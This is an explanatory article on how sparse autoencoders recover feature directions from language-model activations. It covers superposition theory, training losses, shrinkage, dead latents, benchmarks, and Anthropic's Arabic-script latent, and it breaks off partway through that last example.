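# Sparse autoencoders and the discovery of feature directions in language models

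## Activations, directions and superposition

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one. In a language model, these states are lists of numbers that the model computes partway through processing a word. The autoencoder rebuilds each list from a few elements, chosen from a stock of thousands or millions. Each element is a direction in the space of those numbers. Researchers don't decide beforehand what the directions should stand for, but many match something a person can recognise. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, lists DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text among its early finds. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its inner workings.

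An autoencoder can reconstruct a model's activations well from directions that no one can interpret. Even when a direction's meaning is clear, the model may not use it. For example, a direction can reliably track whether text is French without playing any part in how the model writes French.

### What a model computes for each token

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each token separately. Both compute an update and add it to the vector they received:

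h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Apart from some rescaling, the vector after any layer is therefore the starting vector plus everything that the parts before that point have added. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. The picture of it as a shared channel that every part reads from and adds to goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token, in the residual stream or inside an MLP.

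Inside the MLP, a first set of weights maps the incoming vector to a longer one. A simple function then acts on each number separately. In the classic design this function is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each number in the resulting vector is the activation of one neuron. A second set of weights then maps this vector to one of the original length.

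A toy model might have two numbers in its residual stream and three neurons in its MLP. For some token, the stream holds (2, 1). The neurons have input weights (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so they compute 3, 1 and −1. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the MLP's activation is (3, 1, 0). For each unit of its value, the first neuron adds (0, 0.5) to the stream and the second adds (−1, 0). Together they add (−1, 1.5), so the next layer receives (1, 2.5). Real models do the same with thousands of numbers at a time.

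### Reading and writing a direction

The first neuron multiplied each incoming number by a weight and summed the results, giving 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3. This operation, the dot product, measures how far one vector extends along another.

Suppose that the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, stands for "this text is in French". If the stream holds (1, 2.5), the reading is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.6. Adding twice the direction to the stream writes the concept more strongly. The stream becomes (2.2, 4.1), and the reading rises by 2, to 4.6. The reading along (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the first direction, stays at −0.7, so concepts at right angles can share a vector without changing each other's readings.

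The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent concepts as directions. Some of the evidence is older than the transformer. In word embeddings, which are vectors for single words, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen", as if one direction carried gender and another royalty. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) add the practical argument that neural networks consist mostly of linear operations, so a neuron in the next layer can pick up a concept in a single step if the concept lies along a direction. Barez and colleagues separate a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts have directions, from a strong one, that all do. Experiments give good support for the weak version, but there is a growing list of counterexamples to the strong one, including features that spread over several interacting dimensions.

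The vector used to read a feature need not be the one used to write it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) illustrate this with "cat" and "happy" in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Suppose a model writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). These directions overlap, so reading "cat" with (1, 0) also picks up 0.6 for every unit of "happy". Reading with (1, −0.75) avoids this interference, because that vector's dot product is 1 with the "cat" direction and 0 with the "happy" direction. A sparse autoencoder also has separate weights for reading and writing, and it is not obvious which of them, if either, gives the feature's true direction.

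### Probes and unsupervised discovery

The older way to find a direction is to train a probe. A researcher who wants the direction for French collects sentences in French and in other languages, records the model's activations on them, and fits a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier is linear, its weights are a direction. This kind of work was common between 2016 and 2019 and showed, for example, that syntactic categories and sentence length are present in a model's activations.

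A probe tests only for features that someone thought to look for, and its success is modest evidence. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, grade claims about features on a six-level scale, from "the information is there" to "this explains the computation", and they put a successful probe near the bottom. A claim near the top needs an intervention, in which researchers change the feature and measure the effect on the model's behaviour.

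Unsupervised discovery starts from activations without labels. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that this is necessary because models may rely on concepts and procedures that no human would propose. Their example is a small transformer that learned modular addition (clock arithmetic) using Fourier transforms, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect and would not have thought to write a probe for. Without labels, however, researchers must work out afterwards what each direction represents, and they have no correct answers to check against.

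### Neurons that answer to several things

If concepts are directions, the neurons of an MLP are the obvious place to look for them first. The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions and makes features somewhat more likely to align with them. The residual stream has no such preferred axes, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing what the model computes.

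Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated kinds of input. In the vision model Inception v1, one neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, one of which responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. An observer who sees a high value on that neuron cannot tell from it whether the model is processing a bibliography or a conversation, and an experimenter who switches the neuron off interferes with the processing of all four kinds of text.

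Several things could make a neuron respond to more than one feature. The simplest is rotation. If two features lie along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), they are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though the two dimensions have room for both and two dot products separate them perfectly.

The training objective of language models may be another cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for the first feature alone, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two of the four, the model always guesses between two tokens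 and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so the polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss. The group had tried to train models without superposition by forcing very few neurons to be active at once, but found that the neurons stayed polysemantic.

### The superposition hypothesis

Superposition is the explanation that led to sparse autoencoders for language models. On this account, a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, so each neuron takes part in many features and polysemanticity is unavoidable.

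Nobody knows a language model's features in advance, so Elhage and colleagues invented some. Each input x in their experiments is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1. A matrix W squeezes the list into a shorter vector h = Wx with only m numbers, and the same matrix transposed, with a bias b and a ReLU, tries to restore the original:

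x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance Iᵢ: L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)². Column i of W is the learned direction for feature i, so the researchers could inspect these directions directly.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network keeps depends on sparsity. When features are usually present, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it keeps four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it keeps all five, arranged in a pentagon. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behave much the same way. Without the ReLU, a network never keeps more features than it has dimensions, however sparse the data is.

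Two features can share one dimension if the first pushes its value h up and the second pushes it down, so that h = x₁ − x₂. A ReLU on h then recovers the first feature, and a ReLU on −h recovers the second. Shi and colleagues calculate the expected squared error for features that are either on or off, each on with probability p. Sharing fails only when both features are on, because they cancel and neither is recovered, which gives an expected error of 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and treating the other as always absent gives an error of p. Sharing therefore has the lower error whenever p is below one half. If each feature is on 5% of the time, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 with a dedicated dimension.

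In the same example, no linear readout of h can explain more than half of the variance of either feature, however rare the features are, while the ReLU readout becomes nearly perfect as they become rarer. A poor score from a linear probe therefore does not prove that the feature is missing.

The same trade-off applies in larger networks. Representing another feature lowers the loss, but its overlap with the others, which Elhage and colleagues call interference, raises it. When only one feature is active, the ReLU sets negative interference to zero, so it doesn't raise the loss, and a slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference. Neighbours in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31, so the bias is needed to remove their interference. When the researchers varied sparsity and importance, the best arrangement for an extra feature changed abruptly, from ignoring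 it to having it share a dimension to giving it its own.

### How many directions fit

Five directions arranged in a pentagon are crowded, but spaces with many dimensions have much more room. A space of d dimensions holds at most d directions at right angles to one another. If the angles can differ slightly from 90 degrees, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with d. One reason to expect this is that two random directions in a large space are usually nearly perpendicular. If both have length 1, their dot product is a sum of d small terms, some positive and some negative, which mostly cancel. Its typical size is about 1/√d, or 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000.

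Interference still adds up across the features that are active together. If k features are active and their combined disturbance of any one reading must stay below some tolerance ε, each overlap should stay below ε/k. Since overlaps are around 1/√d, that takes on the order of k²/ε² dimensions, multiplied by a factor of log m to keep every pair among all m features within the limit. Garg and colleagues proved that, for a fixed tolerance, a width of order k² log m is enough for linear readout and that a much smaller width is not. With the slower, nonlinear decoding of compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that recovers sparse signals from few measurements, a width of order k log(m/k) is enough. In both cases, the required width grows only logarithmically with the total number of features but much faster with the number active at once, so a layer can represent a very large number of features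 if few are active together.

Language models have room for superposition, but researchers still dispute whether they use it. Elhage and colleagues wrote of their own results that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and four years later Barez and colleagues still list superposition among hypotheses that nobody has rigorously proved. Much of the evidence cited for superposition also fits other explanations. Polysemantic neurons can come from rotation or from the training objective. Successful probes show that some concepts have directions, but that would be equally true if there were few enough directions for them all to be at right angles to each other. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model each explanation accounts for. A direct test would require finding and counting the features that the model represents.

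### Who took up the idea

The idea of superposition had precursors in studies of word embeddings. But according to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a reissue of Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, the toy models prompted the effort to undo superposition with dictionary learning. Dictionary learning is a family of methods, used in 1990s vision research, that represent data as sums of a few elements from a large set.

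The first results came within three months. In December 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, then at the AI company Conjecture, posted an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They generated artificial activations from twice as many known directions as there were dimensions, and trained a very simple autoencoder to rebuild them with few active units. To their "slight surprise", the autoencoder's weights came close to the original directions, even when it had several times more units than there were directions to find. They also tried a small six-layer language model, but the results looked different enough from those on artificial data that they could not tell whether they had found the model's features. Others, including Trenton Bricken at Anthropic, soon reproduced the artificial-data result, as *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*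 records.

Results on language models followed in the autumn of 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) came out in September. Sharkey, by then at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, was a co-author. Anthropic's study of the 512-neuron model came out in October. In 2024, OpenAI trained far larger autoencoders on the activations of GPT-4, and Apollo Research changed the training objective so that an autoencoder had to preserve the model's output, not just its activations.

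## How a sparse autoencoder learns directions

Training starts with a large set of activations. Bricken and colleagues ran their one-layer transformer over 40 million passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, and recorded the values of its 512 neurons. They kept the activations for 250 tokens from each passage and shuffled them, so that each batch of 8,192 came from many texts. Training took a million steps and used just over 8 billion activations, each only once. The autoencoder's only input was the activations, and the transformer's weights stayed fixed throughout.

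### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An activation x, a list of n numbers, goes through three steps:

x̄ = x − b_d

f = ReLU(W_e x̄ + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The autoencoder first subtracts a bias b_d, a vector near the middle of the data. Anthropic's team started b_d at the geometric median of the activations, a kind of average that outliers have little effect on, and then adjusted it during training.

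In the second step, the encoder computes a value for each of the autoencoder's m hidden units, which researchers call latents. The matrix W_e has one row of n numbers for each latent. A latent's value is the dot product of its row with x̄, plus the latent's bias, with negative results set to zero. The list of all m values, f, is the code for x.

The third step, the decoder, turns the code back into an activation. Each column of W_d is the direction that one latent contributes to the reconstruction. If dᵢ is the column for latent i, then

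x̂ = b_d + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

The columns together form the dictionary. The run that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely had 512 neurons and 4,096 latents, so each matrix held about 2.1 million weights.

For each activation, the loss has two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first term of the loss is the squared length of the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. The second term is the L1 penalty, the sum of all the latent values multiplied by a coefficient λ that the researchers choose. Each training step computes the average loss on a batch, calculates how a small change to each weight would affect it, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.

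Without the sparsity penalty, an autoencoder could reconstruct every activation perfectly and still learn no useful directions. It could use one latent for each neuron axis and another for the opposite direction, which would provide no more insight than the neurons themselves.

The columns of W_d must also have length 1. Otherwise, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, training could lower the penalty by making the directions longer. Doubling dᵢ and halving fᵢ leaves the reconstruction unchanged and halves that latent's share of the penalty. In its later work on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic dropped this constraint and changed the penalty to multiply each latent's value by the length of its direction. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves that the two versions have the same solutions, apart from scaling.

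### One activation, many codes

Three directions in a plane are enough to show what the penalty does. Let them stand at 120 degrees to one another:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The three directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ sum to zero, so adding the same amount of each to a reconstruction doesn't change it. Every code of the form (2 + t, t, t), with t zero or more, therefore reconstructs the activation x = 2d₁ with zero error. The L1 norm of such a code is 2 + 3t, which is lowest at t = 0, so the L1 penalty selects (2, 0, 0), the code with a single active latent.

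Penalizing the number of active latents would reward sparse codes more directly. The average of this number over many tokens is called L0. But in the example, the number is 3 for every positive t and drops to 1 only when t reaches zero, so a small change in t usually doesn't affect it. Gradient-based training needs a slope to follow, which the L1 penalty provides because it falls steadily as t shrinks.

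### Why the encoder and decoder directions differ

The penalty determines which code is best, but the encoder has to compute that code in one pass. Suppose the three rows of the encoder's weight matrix are d₁, d₂ and d₃, and there are no biases. For x = 2d₁, the dot products of x with the rows are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which gives the correct code (2, 0, 0).

Now let x = 2d₁ + d₂, which is the vector (1.5, 0.87). The dot products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the encoder returns (1.5, 0, 0) and misses d₂. This happens because d₁ and d₂ point partly away from each other. The 2d₁ term lowers the dot product with d₂ by 1, which cancels the 1 that d₂ contributes. The reconstruction is (1.5, 0), with a squared error of 0.75.

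Different encoder rows would solve this case, just as a different reading vector separated "cat" from "happy". The row (1, 0.58) is at right angles to d₂ and gives the correct reading of 2 for the first latent. The row (0, 1.15) is at right angles to d₁ and gives the correct reading of 1 for the second. If the third row is unchanged, the encoder returns (2, 1, 0), and the reconstruction is exact. Each new row is 30 degrees from the matching decoder direction.

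But the new rows do worse on other activations. For 2d₁ + d₃ they return (1, 0, 0), with a squared error of 1, compared with 0.75 for the original rows. Training produces rows that work well on average for the combinations that occur in the data.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who repeated the study by Bricken and colleagues on another one-layer model, describes the encoder as detecting features and the decoder as representing them. An encoder row has to pick up its feature while avoiding interference from similar ones, whereas a decoder column only has to match the feature's direction. In Nanda's autoencoder, the median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder row and its decoder column was 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors scaled to length 1.) Anthropic's team found three latents for different kinds of base64, a way of writing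 binary data as text. The latents' decoder directions were close together, but their encoder rows were further apart, which helped distinguish the three kinds.

Cunningham and colleagues instead used the same weights for the encoder and decoder. They expected the direction that detects a feature to be nearly the same as the direction that defines it, and sharing weights halved the memory needed. It also left only one direction per feature to interpret. They saw no loss in performance on residual-stream activations, but some on MLP activations. The evidence from Nanda and Anthropic for separate weights also comes from MLP activations.

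### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty has a side effect even when the autoencoder has found the right direction. Suppose that an activation is exactly 2d₁ and only the first latent is active, with value a. With λ = 0.4, the loss is

(2 − a)² + 0.4a

The correct value, a = 2, gives a loss of 0.8, but the loss is lowest at a = 1.8, where it is 0.04 + 0.72 = 0.76. Because training minimizes the loss, more training won't correct this underestimate.

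In general, the penalty lowers the value of a latent acting alone by λ/2, whatever that value is. In this example the reduction is 0.2, which is 10% of a value of 2 but 40% of a value of 0.5. A latent whose correct value is 0.2 or less becomes zero. The penalty therefore distorts weak features most, and a larger λ makes codes sparser but distorts them more. Lee Sharkey described this systematic undershooting as an open problem in a later comment on the 2022 interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, and noted that other researchers had observed it in practice.

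Many newer autoencoders avoid the L1 penalty for this reason. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) penalise the number of active latents instead. Their encoder uses the JumpReLU, which sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves higher ones unchanged. Above the threshold, a latent's penalty is the same at 2 as at 1.8, so the penalty doesn't shrink its value. The count has no useful gradient, so they train the thresholds with an approximate one. OpenAI's TopK design drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of the largest values.

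### Dictionary learning and compressed sensing

Sparse autoencoders are a form of dictionary learning, which the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field used in 1996 to model how the brain processes sensory input.

Part of dictionary learning is finding the sparse code for each vector, a problem that remains even when the dictionary is known. The code has more unknown latent values than the vector has numbers, so ordinary algebra can't determine them, but compressed sensing methods often can because most of the values are zero.

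Exact recovery is hard to compute. There are roughly 4 × 10²⁹ ways to choose 10 directions out of 4,096, and no known algorithm solves the general problem of finding the best set efficiently, so practical methods approximate the solution. Basis pursuit replaces the count of active elements with the L1 norm, and greedy methods pick one direction at a time. Classical algorithms such as K-SVD also learn the dictionary, alternating between finding codes for many samples and updating the directions.

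A sparse autoencoder replaces the search for each code with one multiplication and a ReLU. This is fast, but *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an encoder of this form cannot match the best sparse codes, however much it is trained, even where compressed sensing guarantees that those codes can be found. In the example of three directions in the plane, the encoder needs one row to read d₁ correctly when d₂ is also present and a different row when d₃ is, but each latent has only one row.

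### When the true directions can be recovered

Suppose a layer's activations are sums of a few features, each with its own direction. Whether any method can find those directions depends on the dictionary and the data.

A classical condition for unique codes uses the spark of the dictionary, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states that if the spark is greater than 2k, no vector has two different codes with at most k active elements. In the plane, any two of the three directions are independent but all three together are not, so the spark is 3. That guarantees unique codes for one active feature but not for two. For example, 2d₁ + d₂ is the same vector as d₁ − d₃. A sparse autoencoder can't use the second code because the ReLU allows no negative values, so the sign constraint restores uniqueness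 here.

Computing the spark of a large dictionary is itself intractable, so theorists often use a related condition, the restricted isometry property. For every code z with at most k active elements, the reconstruction Dz must have nearly the same length as the code:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

A small δ means that any few directions are close to perpendicular. In the plane, the code (1, 1, 0) has a squared length of 2, but d₁ + d₂ has a squared length of only 1, so δ is at least 0.5. Checking every combination in a large dictionary is impossible, so *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) requires the property only for combinations that arise from codes seen in the data. It also requires that no two features always occur together in the data. If "thunder" and "lightning" never appeared apart, one direction for the pair would rebuild the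 activations just as well as two, with a lower sparsity penalty.

These results describe what an ideal method could do. For sparse autoencoders, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) contains a theorem that guarantees recovery under strict conditions. The features must be so rare that almost every activation contains at most one, the dot products between their directions must be zero or negative, and the autoencoder must have enough latents. The example meets the dot-product condition because every dot product is −0.5. The simple encoder recovered 2d₁ but failed on 2d₁ + d₂, which has two active features. The dot-product condition also limits how much superposition the theorem can cover, because at most 2n directions in n dimensions can have dot products that are all zero or negative.

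Dorrell makes no assumption about how the activations arose and asks which latents can exist at a minimum of the loss. Sparse features that occur independently are stable. Mutually exclusive categories, such as "mammal" and "fish", are also stable if their directions are at right angles. But at a minimum, no latent turns on only while another one is active. A dictionary therefore can't contain both a latent for all base64 text and another for digits in base64, even if the model represents both. This is one source of absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs.

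### Tests on artificial data

Each artificial data point in the interim report combined about five of 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, and some directions appeared much more often than others. For each true direction, the team found the decoder direction with the highest cosine similarity, then averaged these similarities to score the dictionary.

The score was near its maximum over almost a tenfold range of penalty weights. Below that range, the autoencoder reconstructed the data well using the wrong directions, so a low reconstruction error did not show that it had learned the right ones. Oversized dictionaries, up to eight times the necessary size, needed a larger penalty weight, partly because the team had divided the penalty by the number of latents, a choice Sharkey later called "pretty silly".

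With a language model, the team had no known true directions to compare against, so it looked for indirect signs that an autoencoder had found the right ones. One sign was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes, since dictionaries that were wrong would probably be wrong in different ways. On the artificial data, agreement peaked at the correct dictionary size. On the six-layer language model, the average similarity never rose above about 0.4. Sharkey later suspected that those autoencoders had not trained for long enough. The follow-up post, *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report*, describes a much smaller model, with 64 neurons in each MLP, on which the results looked more like those on artificial data. One latent responded to the full stop after "Mr". The team very tentatively estimated that one layer held between 512 and 1,024 features.

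The 2022 test was easy. The compressed sensing estimate for recovering k active features out of m is on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions, or about 23 for five active features out of 512, and the data had 256. The features also switched on independently of one another, because the procedure meant to correlate them affected only how common each one was.

Two tests from 2026 are much harder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) put 3,200 directions into 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. By the same estimate, this requires about 101 dimensions, so there are none to spare. They trained four recent designs, though not the original one with an L1 penalty, and gave each the correct number of latents and L0. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions. The other three recovered almost none, even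 though they explained about 67% of the variance. When a few features were common and most were rare, as researchers find in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

TopK's near-perfect score shows that the first version of the problem was solvable, so the other designs failed because of how they learn. The second version shows a bias against rare features that should also affect language models. A rare feature contributes little to the average error, so giving it a latent reduces that error only slightly.

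*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a benchmark with 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and others can occur only when a broader feature is present. The autoencoders each have 4,096 latents, so most features can't have one of their own, which the researchers consider realistic for language models. No design recovered the features perfectly. The best design's latents detected individual features with an F1 score of about 0.88, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Linear probes trained with the correct answers averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. The autoencoders therefore failed to isolate information that was available to a linear readout.

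### Why Anthropic chose a plain encoder

Bricken and colleagues knew of better methods for finding sparse codes, and tried several before settling on an autoencoder. Their first reason for choosing it was that it can train on billions of activations, and finding the features of a model trained on a large and varied body of text takes a great many.

The second reason was a concern that iterative methods might be "too strong", extracting features that are mathematically present in the activations but that the model cannot access. An autoencoder's encoder is a linear map followed by a ReLU, much like the first half of an MLP layer, so it should be about as good at separating features as the model's own components. In the plane example, a neuron with input weights d₂ would fail to detect the d₂ in 2d₁ + d₂, just as the simple encoder did. Detecting it with a stronger method would not be evidence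 that the model could detect it too.

The argument is only approximate, because thousands of neurons in a later layer process each activation, and the layers after that can combine their outputs. A model may therefore be able to separate features that a single linear map and ReLU cannot. Bricken and colleagues presented the point as a worry and didn't test it.

The benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso offers some support for simple encoders, because a design with a stronger encoder learned a worse dictionary. This is a different problem from finding features that a model can't use. The stronger encoder uses matching pursuit, which picks the direction with the largest dot product, subtracts its contribution and repeats the process on what is left. For 2d₁ + d₂, it would first choose d₁ with a value of 1.5 and then d₂ with a value of 0.75, which cuts the squared error from 0.75 to 0.19. On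 the benchmark, this design had the best reconstructions, but its directions matched the true ones poorly. As the researchers packed the features more tightly, its reconstructions improved while its directions got worse. They concluded that it was exploiting accidental overlaps between directions.

### Dead latents and resampling

Some latents stop activating during training and never recover. If a latent's value is zero for every activation in a batch, a small change to its encoder row doesn't affect the loss, and its decoder direction contributes nothing to any reconstruction. Both get zero gradient, so training doesn't change them. In the interim report's artificial data, these dead latents appeared when the penalty was too strong or the dictionary was larger than the number of true features.

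Anthropic's remedy was resampling. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, Bricken and colleagues looked for latents that had not activated in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activations. They then gave each one a new start:

1. They measured the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 activations and drew one at random for each dead latent, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
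2. They scaled that activation to length 1 and made it the latent's new decoder direction.
3. They pointed the encoder row the same way, with a fifth of the average length among live latents, and set its bias to zero.
4. They cleared the optimiser's record of past gradients for these weights.

Each restarted latent therefore points towards an activation that the autoencoder rebuilds badly, and its short encoder row initially keeps it from disturbing the other latents. The procedure lowered the loss and produced more latents that people could interpret. It also caused sudden jumps in the loss, and restarting latents too often made training break down. A version in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points the new direction at the reconstruction error instead of the whole activation, so the latent starts with the part the autoencoder failed to rebuild.

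Bricken and colleagues also found latents that were almost dead, activating on about one token in ten million. Hardly any of these were interpretable, and the team judged them to be a product of the training process rather than a property of the transformer.

Most recipes today add a loss term that trains dead latents to rebuild what the live ones miss. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), between 61% and 83% of latents at three layers of the language model Qwen3-8B were dead after a short training run without such a term, and the share was close to zero with it.

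Resampling and extra loss terms revive dead latents, but they don't show why the latents died. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) found in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* that many latents are dead before training begins. Suppose one coordinate of the activations is always about 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A latent whose starting weight on that coordinate is −0.01 receives a constant −10 from it. The rest of the input can hardly ever outweigh that, so the latent never activates. If the weight is +0.01 instead, the latent activates on every input.

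The bias b_d can correct this by moving to the mean of the activations, but when the mean is very large, training takes too long to move it there. Subtracting the mean beforehand solves the problem. On AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures, this cut the share of latents that were dead at the start from 98% to under 5%. Language models are easier, and Simon and colleagues trained autoencoders with no dead latents on all the ones they tried.

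### What researchers still decide

Several human decisions shape what a sparse autoencoder can find. The first is where in the model to collect activations. He et al., at Alibaba, trained autoencoders on the residual stream, MLP output and attention output of every layer in two Qwen3 models. They then replaced the models' activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions and measured how much the predictions worsened. Replacing attention outputs generally worsened predictions more than replacing either of the other two.

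They also chose to train the autoencoders on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, although these Qwen3 models are tuned to follow instructions. A feature that rarely occurs in the training text is unlikely to get a latent. The choice of text also affects how well the dictionary suits other material. Dorrell tested trained autoencoders against the mathematical conditions that an optimal dictionary must meet. The autoencoders met these conditions on their training data, but increasingly failed them as the test data became less similar to it.

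Researchers also choose the dictionary size, which is the number of latents. Bricken and colleagues used sizes from 512 to 131,072 for the same 512 neurons, while He and colleagues used about 16,000 or 65,000. A larger dictionary often splits one latent of a smaller dictionary into several narrower ones. Dorrell shows that, in theory, this splitting continues as the dictionary grows until every distinct direction in the data has its own latent. The number of latents an autoencoder finds is therefore not an estimate of how many features the model has.

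Researchers also decide how sparse the codes should be. With an L1 penalty, they do this indirectly by adjusting λ until L0 reaches the level they want. He et al. set targets of 80 and 160 active latents per token. Their autoencoders explained nearly the same share of the variance in the activations at both targets, but those with the higher target generally preserved the model's predictions better.

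On the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, a higher L0 made latents miss fewer occurrences of their features but activate more often when those features were absent. In tests on artificial data, Shi and colleagues report that the L0 at which the decoder directions best match the true ones differs from the L0 at which the latents most accurately indicate when a feature is present.

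## Anthropic's dictionaries for a one-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had no correct directions to compare a dictionary against, so they set three requirements for it in their October 2023 study. People should be able to describe the inputs that activate a latent, the latent's effect on the rest of the model should fit that description, and the latents together should account for much of what the layer does.

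A latent is unlikely to meet the second requirement by chance, because the autoencoder receives no information about how the model uses its activations. If a latent that activates on Arabic text also makes the model predict more Arabic, the match must come from the model.

### A transformer with one layer

The team described a one-layer transformer with an MLP as, in some sense, the simplest language model they profoundly did not understand. Their model had 512 neurons and only a 128-dimensional residual stream. They trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a very long run for such a small model, because they hoped this would give it cleaner representations. They also trained a second copy from different random starting weights to compare what the two models learned.

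In a one-layer model, only a rescaling step and two fixed matrices lie between the neurons and the model's predictions. A latent's effect on each possible next token is therefore nearly proportional to its value, and Bricken and colleagues could calculate it directly. This simplicity also makes the model an easy case for a method that looks for directions. They acknowledged that features are more likely to be linear there than in a deeper model, though they took some confidence from Cunningham and colleagues' results on multilayer models.

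### The Arabic latent

One of the 4,096 latents in the main dictionary activates on Arabic script, whether the language is Arabic, Farsi or Urdu. The team first tested its specificity, meaning how often the script is really there when the latent is active. They scored each string s by

log [P(s | Arabic script) / P(s)]

The score is positive when a string is more likely in Arabic-script text than in the data as a whole. A program can compute it without human judgement, because Arabic characters have their own ranges in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character.

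Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises with the strength of the activation, from 25% when the latent is barely above zero to 98% when its value is above 5. Strong activations have more effect on the model's predictions, so the team considered them more important to interpret correctly.

Sensitivity is how often the latent is active when Arabic script is present. The latent sometimes fails to activate on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article. In the failures that the team examined, another latent for Arabic script was active instead. The tokeniser also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and the main latent usually activates only on the second, while a different latent activates on the first. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent's value and the computed score was 0.74.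 "Arabic script" is therefore a good description of what the latent detects, but the dictionary divides the script among several latents.

Bricken and colleagues next tested the latent's effect on predictions. They multiplied its decoder direction by the MLP's output weights, and then by the matrix that produces the logits, the scores from which the model computes the probability of each next token. This gave one number for every token in the vocabulary. Most of the numbers clustered around zero. A much smaller cluster lay far above zero, and its tokens were Arabic characters and the fragments that make them up.

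Such weights could overstate the latent's role if they were too small to matter in practice, or if the latent were active only where the rest of the model had already ruled those tokens out. To check, the team ran the model as far as the MLP, subtracted the latent's contribution from the activation, and let the model finish. Its predictions of Arabic tokens got worse at both high and moderate activation levels. The only predictions that improved were of punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts. The team also held the latent at its highest observed value while the model continued the sequence "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10". Across their tests of this kind, the generated text matched the interpretation of the latent.

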